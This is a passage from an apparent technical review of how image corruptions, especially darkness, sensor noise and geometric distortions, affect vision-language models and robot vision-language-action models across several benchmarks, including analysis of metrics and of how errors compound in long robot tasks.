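| Shrinking (downsampling) | 4.9 | 9.7 | 8.8 | 6.7 |

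Shot noise reduces performance more than twice as much for InternVL3.5 and Gemma 3 as for Qwen and Molmo. Model size doesn't explain the difference, since the smallest Qwen and Molmo models have 4 billion parameters and Gemma has 12 billion.

"Brightness" in this benchmark means darkening, which ImageNet-C lacks. The high setting multiplies pixel values by 0.1, a loss of about 7.3 EV under the 1/2.2 gamma curve. On MMBench, Saxena and colleagues report an average drop of only 1.6 points for the nine models, but a drop of 3.99 points for the three Qwen models.

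The second figure is probably an error. Only about 3.1% of the Qwen models' answers changed from right to wrong under this darkening, so their accuracy can't have fallen by more than about 3.1 points. Across all nine models, the share is 4.2%, so the true average drop can't exceed 4.2 points. High shot noise lowers the nine models' accuracy by about 8.5 points on average.

Noise therefore does more harm than darkening here, just as it does more harm than brightening in classification. Yet darkening changes the pixels about twice as much as shot noise, if the images' tones are evenly spread. The comparison leaves out the noise a camera would add in a dark scene.

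How much darkness lowers a model's score depends on the questions and pictures, however. In DarkEQA, almost the same loss of light, without noise, lowered the open models' scores by about 10 points. The answer to a DarkEQA question may be in a dark corner of a room, whereas a model can often answer MMBench's questions from a few large shapes.

#### Is geometry worse than noise?

Saxena and colleagues conclude that VLMs are "semantically strong but spatially fragile". The MMBench results support this for enlarging and elastic distortion, which do far more damage than any noise or lighting change, but less clearly for other spatial changes. Rotations of up to 30 degrees and perspective changes are never among a model's five worst changes at the high setting, while shot noise is for three of the nine models.

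The enlargement results are also hard to interpret. Enlarging an image sixfold lowers scores by about four times as many points as shrinking it to 15% of its width and height, even though enlarging shouldn't remove any detail and shrinking leaves only about 2% of the pixels. Interpolation artefacts, which Saxena and colleagues suggest as the cause, can't easily explain this. If the program crops the enlarged image back to its original size, only 1/36 of the scene remains, and the test measures the effect of missing content. The models' handling of very large images could be another cause.

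Frosted-glass blur lowers scores by an average of 8.1 points at its low setting and by less at stronger ones. ImageNet-C's version blurs the picture, swaps nearby pixels and blurs it again. If this version works the same way, the low setting leaves the swapped pixels visible as grain, and the stronger ones smooth them away. The low setting may then harm models because it resembles noise.

Tone changes also vary in how much harm they do. Stretching the contrast to the full range doesn't lower the MMBench score, but inverting all tones lowers it by 10.1 points. Solarizing, which inverts only the brighter tones, lowers it by about 10 points at the high setting. Inversion reverses the order of tones from dark to light, which darkening preserves. Models seem to cope better with a lighting-like change when it keeps that order.

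Some of these changes also alter the correct answer. A red car is no longer red after color inversion, and mirroring a picture swaps left and right. Part of the 10-point drops for inversion and vertical flips may therefore come from questions whose stored answers are no longer correct. Noise and ordinary darkening rarely change the correct answer.

MMMU-Pro sets a different task from MMBench, but zoom blur, enlarging and elastic distortion again cause the largest drops at the high setting for nearly every model. The average drops are 9.0, 8.7 and 8.6 points respectively. Noise and lighting changes rank among a model's five most harmful changes only four times across the nine models, with drops of 1.9 to 2.5 points, which are small enough to be due to chance. Shot noise does not stand out as it did on MMBench.

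Smaller drops also increase less consistently with severity. On MMMU-Pro, 56% of the combinations of model and corruption have a smaller drop at some stronger setting than at a weaker one, compared with 30% on MMBench. If the three drops for each combination were in random order, this would happen 83% of the time. MMMU-Pro has so few questions and such small drops that much of the inconsistency there may be due to chance.

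### Answers that don't need the picture

A VLM can sometimes answer a question without using the image. If the question asks what a person in a kitchen is holding, its wording suggests a likely answer, and the answer choices may rule out others. A model that relies on such expectations from text, known as a language prior, keeps its score when the image becomes unreadable, so high accuracy under noise doesn't prove that the model can still recognize what the image shows.

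To measure this effect, Saxena and colleagues also give the models the questions without pictures. Visual gain is the difference this makes:

$$\mathrm{VG} = A_{\text{clean}} - A_{\text{no image}}.$$

Seeing the picture raises the models' accuracy by an average of 46.7 points on MMBench and 11.9 on MMMU-Pro. Without it, they still answer about 41% of MMBench questions and 24% of MMMU-Pro questions correctly. If a corruption destroys half of what the picture contributes, accuracy falls by about 23 points on MMBench but only 6 on MMMU-Pro, although the visual failure is equally bad.

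The paper corrects for this by dividing each drop by the visual gain:

$$\mathrm{RCE} = \frac{A_{\text{clean}} - A_{\text{corrupted}}}{\mathrm{VG}} \times 100\%.$$

This "relative corruption error" is different from Hendrycks and Dietterich's measure of the same name. At 100%, a model does no better with the corrupted picture than with no picture. High-strength enlarging reaches 66% on MMBench and 73% on MMMU-Pro, so the much smaller drop in score on MMMU-Pro is mostly because pictures contribute little there.

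A small visual gain also makes the ratio unstable. For Qwen3-VL-4B on MMMU-Pro, the ratio exceeds 100% under two corruptions, which Saxena and colleagues call "truly adversarial". The model's drop is 7.4 points and its visual gain is 7.1, a difference of one question in 324.

Longer reasoning can make a model more dependent on the picture. Qwen3-VL-8B gets 35.2% of MMMU-Pro right when it answers directly, and the version that reasons at length first gets 50.0%. Under each version's worst corruption, the scores fall to about 26% and 27%, leaving almost no benefit from the extra reasoning. The worst corruption was a geometric or resampling change in both cases, so this comparison doesn't show whether reasoning helps in dim light.

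The AlexNet-style ratio has the same weakness for VLMs as for classifiers. On MMBench, Qwen3-VL-30B has an mCE of 62.9 relative to Gemma 3, the least accurate model on clean pictures. Qwen's clean error is 63% of Gemma's, so almost all of its advantage in mCE comes from its accuracy on clean pictures.

### Bad light in robot scenes

*RoboStressBench* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) contains about 7,200 examples of scenes that a robot might face, made difficult by materials, viewpoint, lighting or geometry. Some pictures come from existing datasets, some are new photographs and others are edited versions of ordinary pictures. The tasks include answering questions about objects and plans, and pointing to a target or drawing a box around it.

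The lighting group separates scenes that are too bright or too dark overall from scenes where only part of the image is. The table gives percentage accuracies for some of the 16 models and the average over all 16.

| Model | All scenes | Too bright | Partly too bright | Too dark | Partly too dark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 58.0 | 63.5 | 71.3 | 60.1 | 56.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 46.2 | 54.4 | 65.9 | 41.8 | 53.4 |
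| Gemini-3.1 | 44.8 | 45.6 | 54.1 | 44.3 | 46.6 |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 29.9 | 26.4 | 55.8 | 28.2 | 35.4 |
| Average of 16 models | 45.7 | 45.8 | 63.5 | 44.8 | 48.7 |

Local glare gives the highest accuracy of the four, which makes sense if a window or lamp is overexposed but the relevant object isn't. Average accuracy is almost the same for scenes that are too bright and scenes that are too dark. But these columns contain different scenes and questions, so they don't measure how much the lighting itself lowers accuracy.

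Measuring how much a visual difficulty lowers accuracy requires images of the same scene with and without it. Wu and colleagues use pairs made by editing pictures, and report losses of 15.5 points for Qwen3-VL and 24.1 for Qwen3.6. These losses are averaged over all four kinds of difficulty, so the share due to lighting is unknown. InternVL3.5 lost only 0.1 points, but it got just 10% right on the original pictures. It had little accuracy to lose, so its small drop is not evidence of robustness.

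Wu and colleagues also score boxes strictly, counting one as correct only if its IoU is at least 0.95. A box 100 pixels wide that is shifted sideways by 3 pixels fails, even though a robot might still grasp the object. Low scores on these tasks may reflect small position errors more than a failure to recognise objects in poor light.

Repairing the image with a method called StressDART raised overall accuracy from 43.2% to 49.0%. Qwen3-VL-4B first identifies the main problem, an image-editing model tries to correct it, and Qwen then answers using both the original and the edited image. But image-editing models can invent details, which makes them riskier for a robot than a simple exposure change.

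### Robots that act on what they see

A vision-language-action model (VLA) takes camera images and an instruction, such as "put the bowl on the plate", and outputs movements for a robot arm. In *RawVLA*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) examine how a VLA's success depends on the camera's image processing. They run simulated tasks from LIBERO and RoboTwin 2.0, convert the rendered frames to approximations of RAW images, and vary one processing step at a time.

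Exposure matters most of the five properties tested. Vision-language-action models (VLAs) succeed within a limited range around the default exposure and fail when the image becomes much darker or brighter. World-action models, which also learn to predict how a scene will change, tolerate an even narrower range. Training with varied lighting on RoboTwin helped somewhat, but the models still failed at extreme exposures.

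Liu and colleagues vary sensor noise separately from brightness. With brightness restored, vision-language-action models (VLAs) tolerate mild noise but perform much worse once the noise is moderate. World-action models fail at lower noise levels. Under heavy noise on RoboTwin, the VLA Qwen3-OFT still completed some tasks, while the world-action model FastWAM failed almost completely.

This differs from the usual ranking in classification, where noise does more harm than brightness changes. But the exposure test reaches extremes at which most of the scene is black or white. Because the tests don't share a scale of strength, the results don't show that robots are more sensitive to changes in light than to noise of equal strength.

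Another possible reason is that random noise changes from frame to frame, giving a policy new chances to locate an object, but a bad exposure lasts as long as the light and camera settings stay the same.

The number of brightness levels mattered least. VLAs worked about as well with 3 bits per channel (eight levels) as with the full range. VLMs did much worse on DarkEQA's darkest pictures, which had 16 levels, all close to black. The models and tasks differ, but the results suggest that where the levels lie matters more than how many there are.

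#### Changing the light

In a second test, Liu and colleagues change the lamps in the simulator and compare a fixed ISP with RawVLA, a small network that sets exposure, white balance, colour correction and tone curve for each frame. They train RawVLA to improve the robot's actions and leave the VLA unchanged. The table gives percentage success rates on LIBERO for a widely used VLA, PI-0.5. "Short" averages three groups of shorter tasks, and "long" is a group of tasks with more stages.

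| Light | Fixed ISP, short | Fixed ISP, long | RawVLA, short | RawVLA, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely low | 2.6 | 6.6 | 41.6 | 30.0 |
| Low | 62.5 | 50.8 | 91.7 | 81.8 |
| Normal | 98.4 | 91.8 | 98.4 | 89.2 |
| Too bright | 85.2 | 48.2 | 89.0 | 59.0 |
| Extremely bright | 20.9 | 24.2 | 78.4 | 31.4 |

On the short tasks, low light reduced performance more than excess light did, which agrees with Kotseruba and Tsotsos's results on photographs of real objects. The evidence here is weaker than theirs because Liu and colleagues chose the ranges of low and excess light to look about equally difficult, and no physical unit links the two.

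RawVLA recovers most of the performance lost in low light, so the unchanged VLA could still do the tasks when given a suitable picture. DarkEQA's enhancer and the camera method Lens showed similar gains on some pictures. Here, too, the advantage could have several sources, including RawVLA's training on scenes under altered light and its merging of six frames to reduce noise. Averaging six frames with independent noise would cut the noise by a factor of 2.4 if nothing moves.

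Learning the processing isn't enough by itself to beat the fixed ISP. Four other learned ISPs, also trained with the VLAs, averaged between 9.5% and 42.3% across three VLAs and all five kinds of light, compared with 43.0% for the fixed ISP and 68.8% for RawVLA.

The LIBERO simulator also limits what any ISP can recover, because it outputs finished 8-bit images. Liu and colleagues convert these back to 10-bit RAW, but such a conversion can't restore clipped highlights or separate dark tones that have merged. For RoboTwin, they avoid this problem by taking the light values before tone mapping.

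#### How errors build up

A robot's mistake changes what its camera sees next, whereas a classifier's mistake on one image doesn't affect the next image. If glare makes the arm close its gripper beside a bowl, the next frame shows an empty gripper in a position that the training demonstrations may never have included. The VLA must then act on a scene that is both unfamiliar and badly lit.

The cost can grow faster than the length of the task. Suppose a robot makes a mistake with probability $\varepsilon$ at each of $T$ steps and never recovers. A mistake at step $t$ spoils that step and all later ones, so the expected number of spoiled steps is at most

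$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\varepsilon\,(T-t+1) = \varepsilon\,\frac{T(T+1)}{2}.$$

With $\varepsilon = 1\%$ and 20 steps, that is 2.1 spoiled steps, compared with 0.2 if each mistake affected only its own step. The figure for a robot that detects an empty gripper and tries again is somewhere in between.

The results for PI-0.5 only partly fit this account. With the fixed ISP, excess light lowers success by 13 points on the short tasks and 44 on the long ones. But low light lowers it by 36 points on the short tasks and 41 on the long ones, and under both extremes the model does slightly better on the long tasks than on the short ones.

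The mismatch is clearer if we suppose that a long task has $k$ stages, each as hard as a short task and failing independently. Its success rate would then be $s^k$, where $s$ is the success rate on short tasks. The results in normal light give $k = 5.3$ and those in excess light give $k = 4.6$, which are reasonably close. With $k = 5.3$, success on long tasks in low light should be about 8%, but it is 51%.

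One explanation is that failures in poor light aren't independent. The same lamp lights every stage, so a robot that can see well enough to pick up the first object can probably see the second too. The long tasks also use different scenes and objects, some of which may be easier to see in the dark. To separate these causes, researchers would need to record the stage at which each run fails.
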